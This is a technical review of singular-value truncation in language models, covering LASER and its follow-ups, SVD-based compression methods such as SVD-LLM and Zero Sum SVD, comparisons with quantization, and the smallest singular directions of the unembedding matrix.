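Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, show that real models depend heavily on such statistics. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. They searched for the smallest sets of weights that reproduce these predictions when all other weights outside the embeddings and normalisation layers are set to zero. In Pythia-1B, keeping 0.17% of the non-embedding weights was enough to produce per-token losses that had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a bigram model. Removing these sets from trained models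 made their predictions of text drastically worse.

Chang and Bergen found that by the end of Pythia-1B's training, 82.1% of the weights in its bigram subnetwork were in MLPs, which agrees with the role of the feed-forward layer in the small transformer. But these weights were most concentrated in the first MLP, whereas the truncations that helped Pythia with factual prompts were in the last MLP. Chang and Bergen selected individual weights, and each weight contributes to many singular components, so their result doesn't show whether bigram statistics are in the leading or trailing components.

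The small transformer also leaves part of the LASER result unexplained. In the synthetic task, the target appears in the sequence, so attention can copy it. "Spain" does not appear in "Madrid is located in", so the model must retrieve it from its weights. Chen and colleagues count this as reasoning because it combines the subject with the relation, but their theory doesn't explain how a model stores or retrieves such facts. It also doesn't explain why Sharma and colleagues got wrong answers of the right kind from GPT-J's trailing components. A preference for common words could explain why the full model outputs "the", but not why the trailing components alone place a director from Mumbai in Pakistan.

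## Later tests of selective truncation

Sharma and colleagues tested LASER on language models released between 2019 and 2023, searching through hundreds of truncations for every task. Later researchers have tried to shorten the search and changed the spectra of newer models in other ways. *Compress to Impress*, which Sreeram and colleagues released in October 2025, is an attempt to shorten the search. Sharma is one of its four authors, and the experiments use GPT-J and RoBERTa again, so it refines LASER but doesn't replicate it independently.

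### The gradient with respect to a singular value

LASER's original search truncates each candidate matrix and measures the accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues first use the gradient of the loss to estimate which matrices are worth truncating. Let G = ∂L/∂W, the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Changing one singular value by a small amount dσᵢ, with all directions fixed, changes W by dσᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ. The change in the loss is the sum of the products of matching entries in G and this matrix, which gives

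∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ.

One backward pass over the examples gives the gradient G, and the directions come from the SVD of W. The paper's title includes the phrase "a single gradient step", but the method never uses G to update the weights.

G is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient at the layer's output, so the derivative with respect to σᵢ is Σ (uᵢᵀδ)(vᵢᵀx), which does not contain σᵢ. In the matrices that Sreeram and colleagues truncated for four tasks, the rank correlation between singular values and their gradients was below 0.04. A component's size therefore gave almost no indication of whether increasing or decreasing it would lower the loss on the task.

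Removing a component lowers its singular value from σᵢ to zero, which changes the loss by about −σᵢuᵢᵀGvᵢ, where G is the gradient ∂L/∂W. Abbasi and colleagues use the same estimate for whitened matrices. Removal should therefore lower the loss if uᵢᵀGvᵢ is positive and raise it if uᵢᵀGvᵢ is negative. Sreeram and colleagues also define G as ∂L/∂W but state the opposite rule, that large negative values mark components to prune. Their rule would be correct if G were the negative gradient.

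The method may work despite this mismatch because it uses the gradients only to rank matrices. It adds up the negative values among the last twenty components of each matrix and selects the five matrices with the most negative totals. A matrix with large negative gradients among its trailing components may well have large positive ones there too. The method then truncates each of the five matrices to nine ranks and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on labelled examples. A poor ranking can therefore exclude a good truncation, but it doesn't affect the scores of the truncations that are tested.

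In the matrix that Sreeram and colleagues truncated for FEVER, the fact-checking task, ten of the twenty most negative gradients belonged to the last twenty of 4,096 components, and another five belonged to the first twenty. Chance would put about 0.1 in each group. Taken at face value, the formula implies that enlarging those ten trailing components would reduce the loss, which would be unexpected if they were noise. But the formula only describes small changes to one component at a time, and a LASER truncation can remove about 4,000 at once.

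### What 100 examples and fewer matrices cost

Sreeram and colleagues argue that a small sample is enough because truncation mainly adapts the model to the format of a task's prompts and answers, which is the same in every example. On GPT-J, using 100 random examples led to the same choice of five matrices as using the full validation set, which has about 13,000 prompts for CounterFact.

They also argue statistically that, with 100 random examples, the squared error of the average gradient is at most a tenth of the variance between examples, with at least 90% probability. This does not guarantee that the matrices are ranked correctly, because the average gradient could itself be small compared with that variance. On Bios Gender, reducing the sample to 80 examples moved the best matrix from the top five to sixth place, and accuracy fell from 88.4% to 80.5%.

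The table shows GPT-J's average gain in percentage points over the unmodified model. The third column leaves out the epistemic reasoning task.

| Search | Gain, eight tasks | Gain, seven tasks | Speed relative to LASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LASER | 8.2 | 9.2 | 1 |
| All matrices, 100 validation examples | 10.4 | 8.2 | 29 |
| Five matrices chosen by gradient, full validation set | 5.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
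| Five matrices, 100 examples | 7.7 | 5.1 | 87 |
| Row groups, all matrices, full validation set | 11.9 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| Row groups, five matrices, 100 examples | 9.2 | 6.9 | 52 |

The gain on epistemic reasoning may not reflect any reasoning. The unmodified GPT-J scored 37.1%, and the original LASER search raised this to 38.3%. Several of the new searches reached between 62% and 63%, and two scored exactly 62.9%, the score to expect if the model had switched from always giving one label to always giving the other. The paper's headline improvement of 24.6 points is the difference between 62.9% and LASER's 38.3%. Counting how often the truncated model gave each label would show whether it had made this switch.

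On the other seven tasks, validating on 100 examples lowered the average gain by about one point, while restricting the search to five matrices lowered it by about three. Most of the three-point loss came from Bios Gender, where the gradient ranking missed the best matrix and accuracy reached only 81.0% instead of 97.5%. On five of the remaining six tasks, all but Bios Profession, the gradient-guided search with full validation matched the original LASER result to within 0.3 points. A sample of 100 is also too small to find modest improvements. On FEVER, LASER's six-point gain almost disappeared when the search used 100 validation examples, because accuracy measured on 100 examples is uncertain by about five points.

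Sreeram and colleagues calculated speed by counting forward passes rather than timing the searches. On CounterFact, the original search and final test need about 6.7 million passes. The fastest version with row groups needs about 72,000, including 53,000 for the final test. These counts leave out the time needed to compute the SVDs, which matters more when there are fewer passes. On RoBERTa, the fast version was 22 times faster than LASER and gained an average of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for LASER.

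### Separate decompositions for groups of rows

The row groups in the table come from a second change to LASER. Sreeram and colleagues hypothesise that the rows of a weight matrix cluster around several low-dimensional subspaces, each with its own noise. If so, a single SVD of the whole matrix would fit each subspace less well than a separate SVD would. They therefore cut the matrix into 2, 4, 8 or 16 blocks of consecutive rows, truncate each block separately and stack the results.

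With a full search, grouping raised GPT-J's average gain from 8.2 to 11.9 points. Most of the difference comes from epistemic reasoning, where a single SVD also reached 62.9% in the search with 100 examples. On the other seven tasks, grouping added only 0.6 points. Part of that may come from having more candidates to choose from, since the grouped search tests five times as many truncations, including all those with a single SVD. On RoBERTa, the average gain rose from 3.3 to 4.5 points, mainly because WikidataQA improved from 30.7% to 36.7%.

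Consecutive rows have no particular reason to belong together, so if distinct clusters of rows were important, finding them should help more than cutting the matrix at arbitrary places. Sreeram and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa with an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each row to its nearest subspace and recalculates the subspaces. Only FEVER improved, from 52.7% to 53.5%, which gives little support to the idea of separate subspaces. A block's trailing components also differ from those of the whole matrix, so success with blocks is weaker evidence about the trailing components of W.

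### Rescaling singular values in newer models

Truncation sets trailing singular values to zero. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, keep every component and change the contrast between large and small ones. They replace each singular value with

σᵢ′ = σ̄ (σᵢ/σ̄)^(1+α),

where σ̄ is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A positive α makes large values larger and small ones smaller, which they call spiking. A negative α moves all values towards σ̄, which they call smoothing. With α = 0.2, a value of 4σ̄ becomes 5.3σ̄ and a value of σ̄/4 becomes 0.19σ̄. With α = −0.2, the same values become 3.0σ̄ and 0.33σ̄. The directions and the geometric mean stay the same.

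They applied the same α to the up- and down-projections in all layers of five instruction-tuned models, without further training. The models were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 8B and 30B. If trailing components were mostly harmful noise, moderate spiking should help and smoothing should hurt.

The results for Llama 3.1 do not fit this prediction. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, BFCL tests whether a model can write correct calls to software functions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge across many subjects. In the table, "Direct" means the prompt tells the model to give no reasoning steps, and all scores are percentages.

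| Task | α = −0.15 | α = −0.1 | Unchanged | α = +0.1 | α = +0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 55.1 | 50.6 | 32.4 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 75.2 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 75.7 |
| MATH, with reasoning | 35.4 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| BFCL | 38.3 | 41.7 | 59.3 | 29.5 | 17.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 39.7 | 44.7 | 41.4 | 36.4 |

The 22.7-point gain on direct GSM8K is far too large to be chance, since the test has 1,319 questions. But the same setting lowered scores on every other task in the table, including GSM8K with reasoning. At α = −0.2, the direct score fell to 24.8%, below the unchanged model's score. Smoothing may have raised the direct score by making the model more likely to ignore the instruction and work through the problem, which the 256-token limit allows. Luan and colleagues show that the gain did not come from fewer formatting errors, but they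 give no answer lengths for these runs.

They ran 35 such comparisons across all five models, on mathematics, science questions and function calls. Seven produced gains of more than four points, all at negative α, which moves the spectrum in the opposite direction to truncation. On BFCL, for example, the smallest Llama model's score rose from 59.8% to 74.3% at α = −0.1 but fell to 22.5% at α = +0.2.

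The gains from smoothing may not have come from strengthening the trailing components, because smoothing also weakens the leading ones, often by more. In one down-projection of Qwen3 8B, α = +0.2 increases the largest singular value by 80%, which implies that it was about 19 times the geometric mean. Smoothing with α = −0.2 would shrink it by 44%, while a singular value at half the geometric mean would grow by only 15%. Rescaling one end of the spectrum at a time would separate the two effects.

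#### Gains chosen on the test questions

Luan and colleagues report, for each model and task, the α that scores highest on the grid they display. Unlike the LASER paper, they do not choose α on separate validation data, and because the grid includes α = 0, the reported gain can never be negative. This matters most for MMLU-Redux, which has about 100 questions in each of its 57 subjects, so a gain of a few points on a single subject could easily be due to chance.

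Averaging over subjects reduces this problem. On MMLU-Pro, three of the five models did best without any change, and the other two gained less than half a point. Strong perturbations in either direction usually hurt performance. Large positive values of α tended to lower scores on tasks that require language understanding and deduction. Moderate smoothing had more varied effects and sometimes improved factual answers.

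Some of the largest gains started from implausibly low scores. On a reasoning task about the order of events, smoothing raised the larger Qwen3 model's score from 2.4% to 52.4%. The task is multiple-choice, so 2.4% is well below guessing and suggests that the unchanged model was not giving its answers in the expected form. The unchanged model also scored 69.0% on MMLU-Pro but only 34.5% on MMLU-Redux, an easier test, where spiking raised its score to 41.2%. Changes in answer format could explain much of these gains.

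### Replications and null results

Independent tests of LASER are hard to find, especially on instruction-tuned and reasoning models from 2025 and 2026. The smoothing experiments changed every MLP layer at once, so they show how newer models respond to changes in the spectrum but do not test LASER's claim about one selected matrix. *Enhancing In-Context Learning Performance with just SVD-Based Weight Pruning* (2024) makes a related claim about in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Attention Speaks Volumes* reports a "very minimal" improvement from using LASER to reduce bias in GPT-J, which is the closest thing to a published null result. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published.

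Hugging Face published an early informal check on an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, with mixed results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Keeping half the rank of every matrix in the top four layers raised the number of problems solved from 29 (17.7%) to 36 (22.0%). Keeping a quarter of the rank improved the score when applied to the top two layers but reduced it to 3.7% when applied to the top four. The check had no separate validation set, and a difference of seven problems could be due to chance.

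*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the nearest evidence for reasoning models. In one experiment, it replaced the singular values of post-trained models with those of their base models, multiplied by a constant for each type of matrix. Scores on four mathematics, science and knowledge tests stayed nearly the same, and some reasoning models improved. The replacement does not target trailing components, so a small gain after changing the spectrum is not by itself evidence that the change removed noise.

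### Denoising or adaptation to a task

Researchers still describe selective truncation as denoising. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, extends LASER to blocks of weights with more than two dimensions and gives denoising as the reason this should help. Sreeram and colleagues combine two explanations, that truncation removes noise from overfitting to the original training data and that adaptation depends mainly on prompting style.

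The layers chosen for GPT-J suggest that the explanation depends on the kind of task. In the full search with row groups, the best truncation for CounterFact, WikidataQA and HotPotQA, where the model has to produce an answer in its own words, was always in the last layer, layer 27. For the five tasks with a fixed set of labels, the best truncations were in layers 7 to 18. A change that removed general noise should help both kinds of task, but the search found no single matrix that was best for both.

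For the open-ended questions, denoising is a reasonable description if "noise" means a preference for generic words that interferes with the answer. The last-layer truncations fit the mechanism that Chen and colleagues found in Pythia, and the same kind of truncation helps on more than one set of questions. For the tasks with fixed labels, adaptation explains the results better. Selection on labelled examples favours whichever truncation moves the model's answers towards the right labels, and on epistemic reasoning the chosen truncation may have done little more than replace one constant answer with another.

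*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) proposes a method for removing statistical noise from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, estimates the noise level in the difference, and deletes the components below a threshold derived from random-matrix theory, so it does not need labelled examples. LASER has no comparable rule and uses task accuracy, which requires labelled examples, to decide how much to remove.

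## Truncating every matrix to compress a model

LASER truncates one or a few matrices chosen for a particular task. A compression method truncates nearly all of a model's matrices, and the smaller model should still do everything the original could. This is a much harder test of the idea that trailing components are noise, because damage accumulates across matrices and can't be hidden by choosing which ones to truncate for each task.

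### How many components a saving costs

Truncating an m × n matrix to rank k leaves two thin factors that hold k(m + n) numbers, so it saves space only if k is below mn/(m + n). That limit is half the components for a square matrix and 80% for a matrix whose sides are in a 1:4 ratio. Most papers on SVD compression use LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Its attention matrices are 4,096 × 4,096 and its MLP matrices are 4,096 × 11,008, so each has 4,096 components.

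| Numbers saved | Components kept, attention matrix | Components kept, MLP matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,048 (50%) | 2,985 (73%) |
| 20% | 1,638 (40%) | 2,388 (58%) |
| 40% | 1,228 (30%) | 1,791 (44%) |
| 60% | 819 (20%) | 1,194 (29%) |

Removing only the smallest tenth of the components, as Staats and colleagues did in Pythia, would make the stored model larger. Compression papers therefore provide little evidence about such small cuts. When they report that shrinking a model by 20% ruined it, the compression had removed 60% of the components in each attention matrix and 42% of those in each MLP matrix.

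### Plain truncation on LLaMA

Wang and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B with plain SVD and three other methods, without further training, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The unmodified model has a perplexity of 5.68.

| Method | 20% saved | 40% saved | 60% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 20,061 | 52,489 | 105,474 |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | 1,727 | 18,156 | 32,194 |
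| ASVD | 11.14 | 1,407 | 57,057 |
| SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 13.11 | 42.30 |

After plain SVD compresses it by 40%, LLaMA-7B predicts text worse than a model that gives every token the same probability. Such a model would have a perplexity of 32,000, because LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Plain truncation harms larger models much less. With a 20% saving, perplexity was 946 for the LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, 54 for the one with 30 billion and 11.3 for the one with 65 billion. The trailing components of the largest model are evidently more nearly dispensable, but removing them still does considerable damage, since even the smaller 30-billion model has a perplexity of 4.10 when unmodified. Some of the other results vary erratically with size; ASVD, for instance, did worse on the 30-billion model than on the 13-billion one.

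### Weighting by the effect on the loss

Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, tested whether components with small singular values are unimportant. In a BERT model fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are, they divided each layer's singular values into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time from all layers. Removing the smallest tenth hurt performance as much as removing the second-largest tenth.

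Their remedy measures the importance of each weight by its empirical Fisher information, which is the average of its squared gradient over the training examples. A weight with large gradients is one whose value the loss depends on. Instead of the plain squared error, they want to minimise

Σᵢⱼ Iᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W′ᵢⱼ)²,

where Iᵢⱼ is the Fisher information of the weight Wᵢⱼ. With a separate importance for every entry, this problem has no closed-form solution in general. They therefore give all the weights that multiply the same input coordinate j a shared importance Iⱼ, the sum of their individual values. With D = diag(√I₁, √I₂, …), the problem becomes an ordinary truncation of WD, and multiplying the result by D⁻¹ gives the compressed matrix.

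For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Summing its square over i gives ‖δ‖²xⱼ². So an input coordinate counts as important if it is large on tokens where the loss is sensitive to the layer's output.

Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the components in BERT's transformer layers, which reduced the whole model from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters. The scores are averages over the GLUE language tasks.

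| Model | Right after truncation | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT | 84.1 | – |
| Plain SVD | 42.9 | 80.1 |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | 59.4 | 82.2 |

The Fisher-weighted matrices preserve more of the model's ability than the plain ones, even though, by the Eckart–Young theorem, they cannot be closer to the original weights.

The last column also helps to interpret the BERT experiment of Staats and colleagues, in which removing the bottom tenth of components after fine-tuning sharply lowered accuracy. In that column, a model that had lost two thirds of its components regained most of its score after another round of training on the same tasks. A sharp drop right after truncation shows that the model was using the removed components, but it may still be able to relearn quickly what they contained.

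The method transfers poorly to LLaMA. At a 20% saving, it reduces perplexity from 20,061 to 1,727, which is still too high for the model to be useful. It also needs gradients for every weight, and Wang and colleagues ran out of memory trying it on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

### Scaling by the size of the inputs

*ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) truncates weight matrices without gradients or retraining. In large language models, a few input coordinates, known as outliers, are far larger than the rest, so small errors in the weights that multiply them cause large errors in the output. ASVD runs a small amount of text through the model, records the average absolute value of each input coordinate, and raises it to a power α to get a scale for that coordinate. It puts these scales in a diagonal matrix S, truncates the SVD of WS, where W is the weight matrix, and multiplies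 the result by S⁻¹ to undo the scaling. Because the scaling enlarges the weights on large inputs, the truncated SVD reproduces those weights more accurately.

Yuan and colleagues also found that truncation harms some matrices more than others. They truncated one matrix of Llama 2 at a time to each of nine sizes and measured perplexity. MLP matrices were more sensitive than attention matrices, so ASVD gives each matrix its own rank. They report that the method can shrink LLaMA models by 10% to 30%, which is consistent with its collapse at 40% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

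ASVD's diagonal matrix S rescales each input coordinate separately, so it cannot represent correlations between coordinates. Suppose a matrix W has two inputs that are always equal, either both 1 or both −1. Let W have a singular value of 3 along the input direction (1, −1)/√2 and a singular value of 1 along (1, 1)/√2. Both coordinates have an average absolute value of 1, so S is the identity and ASVD gives the same result as plain SVD. Truncating to rank 1 keeps the component with singular value 3 and deletes the one that produced the entire output. The truncated matrix always outputs zero because the inputs are always orthogonal to (1, −1).

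### Whitening

SVD-LLM replaces the diagonal matrix with one that accounts for correlations. This is the whitening matrix S, which satisfies SSᵀ = C. Here C = XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs from a calibration text. The total squared output error of a replacement matrix W′ is then

‖WX − W′X‖² = tr((W − W′)SSᵀ(W − W′)ᵀ) = ‖WS − W′S‖².

The left side is an error in outputs, and the right side is a distance between two matrices. If S is invertible, W′S has the same rank as W′, and every matrix of rank k can be written as W′S for some W′ of rank k. The best W′ is therefore the one for which W′S is the closest rank-k matrix to WS. By the Eckart–Young theorem, that closest matrix is the truncated SVD of WS, written Aₖ. The compressed matrix is W′ = AₖS⁻¹, and its squared output error is Σ_{i>k} σᵢ², where the σᵢ are now the singular values of WS.

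For ASVD's diagonal S, the corresponding error is Σ_{i>k} σᵢ² ‖vᵢᵀS⁻¹X‖². The second factor varies between components, so removing a component with a smaller singular value can cause a larger error. Whitening makes this factor 1 for every component.

In the example with two identical inputs, C is zero along (1, −1), so the whitened component in that direction has size zero and truncation removes it. This zero in C also makes S non-invertible. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this by adding a small multiple of the identity to C.

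Wang and colleagues compute S from 256 samples of WikiText-2. Unlike ASVD, their method compresses every matrix by the same proportion, yet whitening alone gives a lower perplexity than ASVD at every compression level they tested. Whitening doesn't correct for errors that build up across layers. Once the early layers are truncated, later matrices receive inputs that differ from those in the calibration data. In the preprint, the researchers therefore refit the output side of each truncated matrix to the inputs it receives after truncation. Refitting lowered perplexity from 66.6 to 42.3 at 60% compression but raised it from 7.94 to 8.25 at 20%, so they used it only at 40% or more.

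The increase in perplexity also depends on the calibration text. At a 20% saving, perplexity rose by 40% on WikiText-2, the source of the calibration samples, and more than doubled on C4, a large collection of web text, from 7.34 to 15.84. Calibrating on C4 instead reduced the C4 perplexity to 13.77 and raised the WikiText-2 perplexity to 8.62. The table above therefore understates how much truncation worsens predictions on text unlike the calibration data.

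### Full-rank weights with low-rank outputs

Whitening can work well even if the singular values of W barely decrease. In *Compressing Transformers*, Yu and Wu (2023) counted the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the energy in the weights, inputs and outputs of two kinds of layer in DeiT-B, a transformer that classifies images. The outputs needed the fewest dimensions, while the weight matrices were nearly full rank. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that large language models also have high-rank weights and low-rank activations, and *Lillama* (2024) also finds that activations have lower rank than weights.

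In the extreme case of an identity matrix, all the singular values are 1, so there is no reason based on their size to remove one component rather than another. But if every input lies in the same 400 of 4,096 dimensions, a matrix of rank 400 can replace the identity matrix without changing the outputs.

Yu and Wu compress a layer by applying principal component analysis to its outputs. They find the k directions along which the outputs vary most, put them in the columns of a matrix Uₖ, and replace W with UₖUₖᵀW, adjusting the layer's constant term to preserve the average output. They removed a third of DeiT-B's parameters this way, and after a short round of training on 2,000 unlabelled images, the model's accuracy was only 0.23 percentage points lower than the original's.

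Apart from the treatment of the average, this is the same truncation as in SVD-LLM. The second-moment matrix of the outputs is WCWᵀ = (WS)(WS)ᵀ, so its eigenvectors are the output directions of WS. Keeping the first k gives UₖUₖᵀWS = Aₖ, so UₖUₖᵀW = AₖS⁻¹. SVD-LLM removes the directions along which the layer's output hardly varies. These need not coincide with any singular component of W, so the fact that a model still works after this compression does not show that the trailing components of W are dispensable.

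### Dividing the cut between matrices

Whitening ranks the components within each matrix but does not determine how many to remove. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) sets each matrix's compression ratio using its theoretical truncation error. *Dobi-SVD* uses backpropagation to learn how many components to keep in each matrix. This took over 19 hours for LLaMA-7B in a test by Abbasi and colleagues, compared with 8 minutes for SVD-LLM.

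Zero Sum SVD, which Abbasi and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, uses gradients to choose components from the whole model at once. It works as follows:

1. It whitens each matrix, computes the SVD, and estimates from the gradient how much removing each component would change the loss.
2. Each matrix offers one candidate for removal, its smallest remaining whitened component.
3. The algorithm keeps a running total of the estimated changes from all removals so far. If the total is zero or below, it next removes a candidate expected to raise the loss. If the total is above zero, it removes one expected to lower it. Among the candidates with the right sign, it takes the one with the smallest estimated effect.
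4. It stops when it has saved enough storage. A matrix that still has too many components for factoring to save space keeps its original weights.

The table gives Abbasi and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, mostly of common sense. In the last row, the algorithm follows truncation with one gradient-based correction and truncates again, repeating this cycle five times.

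| Method | Saving | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 5.68 | 7.34 | 0.55 |
| SVD-LLM | 20% | 7.94 | 15.84 | 0.44 |
| Dobi-SVD | 20% | 8.54 | 10.01 | 0.46 |
| Zero Sum SVD | 20% | 6.74 | 10.74 | 0.50 |
| SVD-LLM | 40% | 13.11 | 49.83 | 0.37 |
| Dobi-SVD | 40% | 13.54 | 23.54 | 0.38 |
| Zero Sum SVD | 40% | 11.44 | 34.13 | 0.41 |
| Zero Sum SVD, corrected | 40% | 9.45 | 26.20 | 0.42 |

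Models that truncation has ruined score about 0.30 on these tests, and the original LLaMA-7B scores only about 0.25 higher. Zero Sum SVD loses a fifth of that gap at a 20% saving and more than half at 40%. The paper claims consistent improvements over earlier methods, but Dobi-SVD has lower perplexity on C4 at both levels.

Abbasi and colleagues also compared several rules for choosing which components to remove. These are the WikiText-2 perplexities.

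| Component removed next | Smallest first within each matrix | 40% saved | 60% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest whitened singular value in the model | Yes | 32,750 | 803,599 |
| Largest predicted fall in loss | Yes | 369,350 | 182,452 |
| Smallest predicted change in loss | No | 88.7 | 341.3 |
| Smallest predicted change in loss | Yes | 12.0 | 51.8 |
| Zero-sum rule | Yes | 11.4 | 45.2 |

The top row shows that even whitened singular values do not identify which components across a whole model can be removed with the least harm. A likely reason is that each one measures an output error in the units of its own matrix. An error of length 1 is negligible where outputs typically have length 100, but it is as large as the output itself where they have length 1. Choosing by size alone would therefore remove too many components from matrices with small outputs. The third and fourth rows show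 that the order of singular values within a matrix does help. Keeping the sum near zero improves only slightly on choosing components with small predicted effects.

The second row is the most direct test of removing components because they seem harmful. This rule removes the components whose removal should lower the loss most, according to the gradient, but doing so destroys the model. The gradient's prediction holds only for small changes, and the rule selects components with large effects. Most of the removed components may look like errors individually, but the model evidently depends on them together.

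The resulting ranks agree with Yuan and colleagues' findings on sensitivity. Compared with an even cut, Zero Sum SVD removes more from the query and key matrices and less from the MLP matrices. LASER's largest gains came from severely truncating MLP matrices, so cutting one of them can improve performance on a single task, even though MLP matrices need the most care when compressing the whole model.

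Other recent methods combine information about inputs and gradients. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) transforms both the input and output sides of a matrix to account for correlations between weights on each side. Plain SVD and the original Fisher-weighted method are special cases of it. *Compressing What Matters* (2026) combines estimates of each neuron's importance with a low-rank approximation that uses calibration data.

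### Pruning and quantization

Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or other blocks of weights instead of singular components. On a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters and a 20% saving, Zero Sum SVD reached an average accuracy of 0.68 on five tests, compared with 0.66 for FLAP, the better of two pruning methods, and 0.70 for the unmodified model. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a 40% saving, it scored 0.45, below four pruning methods (0.48 to 0.53) and the unmodified model (0.65). A version that also stores part of the factors in 8 bits scored 0.57. Abbasi and colleagues write that their method is consistently more accurate than pruning, but at 40% this is true only of the 8-bit version.

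Some of the best results in this literature come from quantization, which means storing numbers in fewer bits. *Dobi-SVD* packs its factors so that each component takes up the space of max(m, n) numbers instead of m + n. For a square matrix, this doubles the number of components that fit in the same space. The Dobi-SVD paper reports a perplexity of 9.07 for LLaMA-7B at a 40% saving, while Abbasi and colleagues list 13.54 for Dobi-SVD without the packing and 8.12 with it. Two models reported at "40% compression" can therefore have been truncated by very different amounts.

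Zero Sum SVD shows that quantization can save storage with a much smaller loss in accuracy than truncation. Saving 60% of LLaMA-7B's storage by truncation alone gives a perplexity of 45.17. Truncating by only 20% and storing the remaining weights in 8 bits instead of 16 saves the same 60%, with a perplexity of 6.73. The 20% truncation without quantization gives 6.74, so halving the bits did not measurably increase perplexity.

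Storing weights in 4 bits harms a model only slightly. When Wang and colleagues stored LLaMA-7B in 4 bits using the GPTQ method, the model shrank from about 13 GB to 3.9 GB and its perplexity rose from 5.68 to 6.21. Every model compressed by truncation alone had a higher perplexity than that, even at a 20% saving. Truncation became useful only below 3.9 GB. GPTQ at 3 bits gave a perplexity of 16.28 in 2.8 GB, whereas combining 4-bit storage with SVD-LLM gave 13.29 in 2.1 GB.

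Rounding changes every weight slightly but leaves all the singular components approximately in place, while truncation removes some components completely. Rounding harms LLaMA-7B far less than truncation does, which would be surprising if most of the model's smaller components were noise.

### Why a single matrix can still improve

Many directions in LLaMA-7B's weight matrices can be removed with little damage to its predictions. At 20% compression, plain SVD and SVD-LLM both keep 40% of the rank of an attention matrix and 58% of the rank of an MLP matrix, but perplexity is 20,061 with plain SVD and 7.94 with SVD-LLM. The difference comes from which directions each method removes, and the singular values of W alone do not identify which ones can be removed safely.

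This is consistent with the gains that Sharma and colleagues found with LASER, because truncating one matrix can lower the loss even when truncating all of them raises it sharply. Suppose that truncating any one of LLaMA-7B's 224 attention and MLP matrices has two effects on the loss. The first-order effect, from the gradient, lowers the loss by 0.01 for half of the matrices and raises it by 0.01 for the other half. The second-order effect, from the curvature of the loss, always adds 0.005. Someone who tests each matrix separately will find 112 whose truncation lowers the loss by 0.005. But when all 224 are truncated, the first-order effects cancel and the second-order effects add up to 1.12, which triples the perplexity. Interactions between layers can make the total much worse.

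Abbasi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they plotted the predicted loss changes for the components that SVD-LLM and Zero Sum SVD remove from LLaMA-7B. Both distributions are centred near zero. Someone who searches through many possible cuts can therefore expect to find some that help, particularly if they measure success on one task.

Without such a selection, truncating even one matrix usually harms the model. When Yuan and colleagues truncated one matrix of Llama 2 at a time, perplexity tended to rise as they removed more. A compression method does this damage in every matrix and has to work on all kinds of text, so it can't rely on gains on a single task to offset the loss.

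## The smallest singular directions of the output matrix

The unembedding is a language model's last matrix, followed only by the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. No later layer can amplify or repair an error made there, so it is easier to trace how each component affects the prediction. Weilun Xu does this for ten models in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Changes along the matrix's smallest components move the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they alter the prediction several times as much.

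### Logit distance and prediction change

Suppose a change to the final hidden state moves the logits by δℓ, a list of V numbers for a vocabulary of V tokens, and moves the predicted probabilities from p to p′. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Xu first subtracts the average from δℓ. The logit distance is then

D = ‖δℓ‖²,

and the prediction change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

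K = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ/p′ₜ).

For small changes, K is close to F = ½ Varₚ(δℓ), which is half the variance of the logit changes when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Writing D and F as sums over pairs of tokens s and t shows how they differ:

D = (1/V) Σ (δℓₛ − δℓₜ)²

2F = Σ pₛpₜ (δℓₛ − δℓₜ)²

The logit distance gives every pair of tokens the same weight, and almost all pairs include an implausible token. F weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so it depends mostly on the few plausible tokens.

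In the paper's example, a model predicting the next word after "She poured the milk into the" gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. Raising the logit of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. With ε = 0.5, D is only 0.5, but the probability of "cup" rises to 73%. Raising the logits of 5,000 implausible tokens by 0.1 and lowering those of another 5,000 by 0.1 gives D = 100 but hardly changes the prediction. A method that minimises the error in the logits would penalise this second change 200 times as much as the first.

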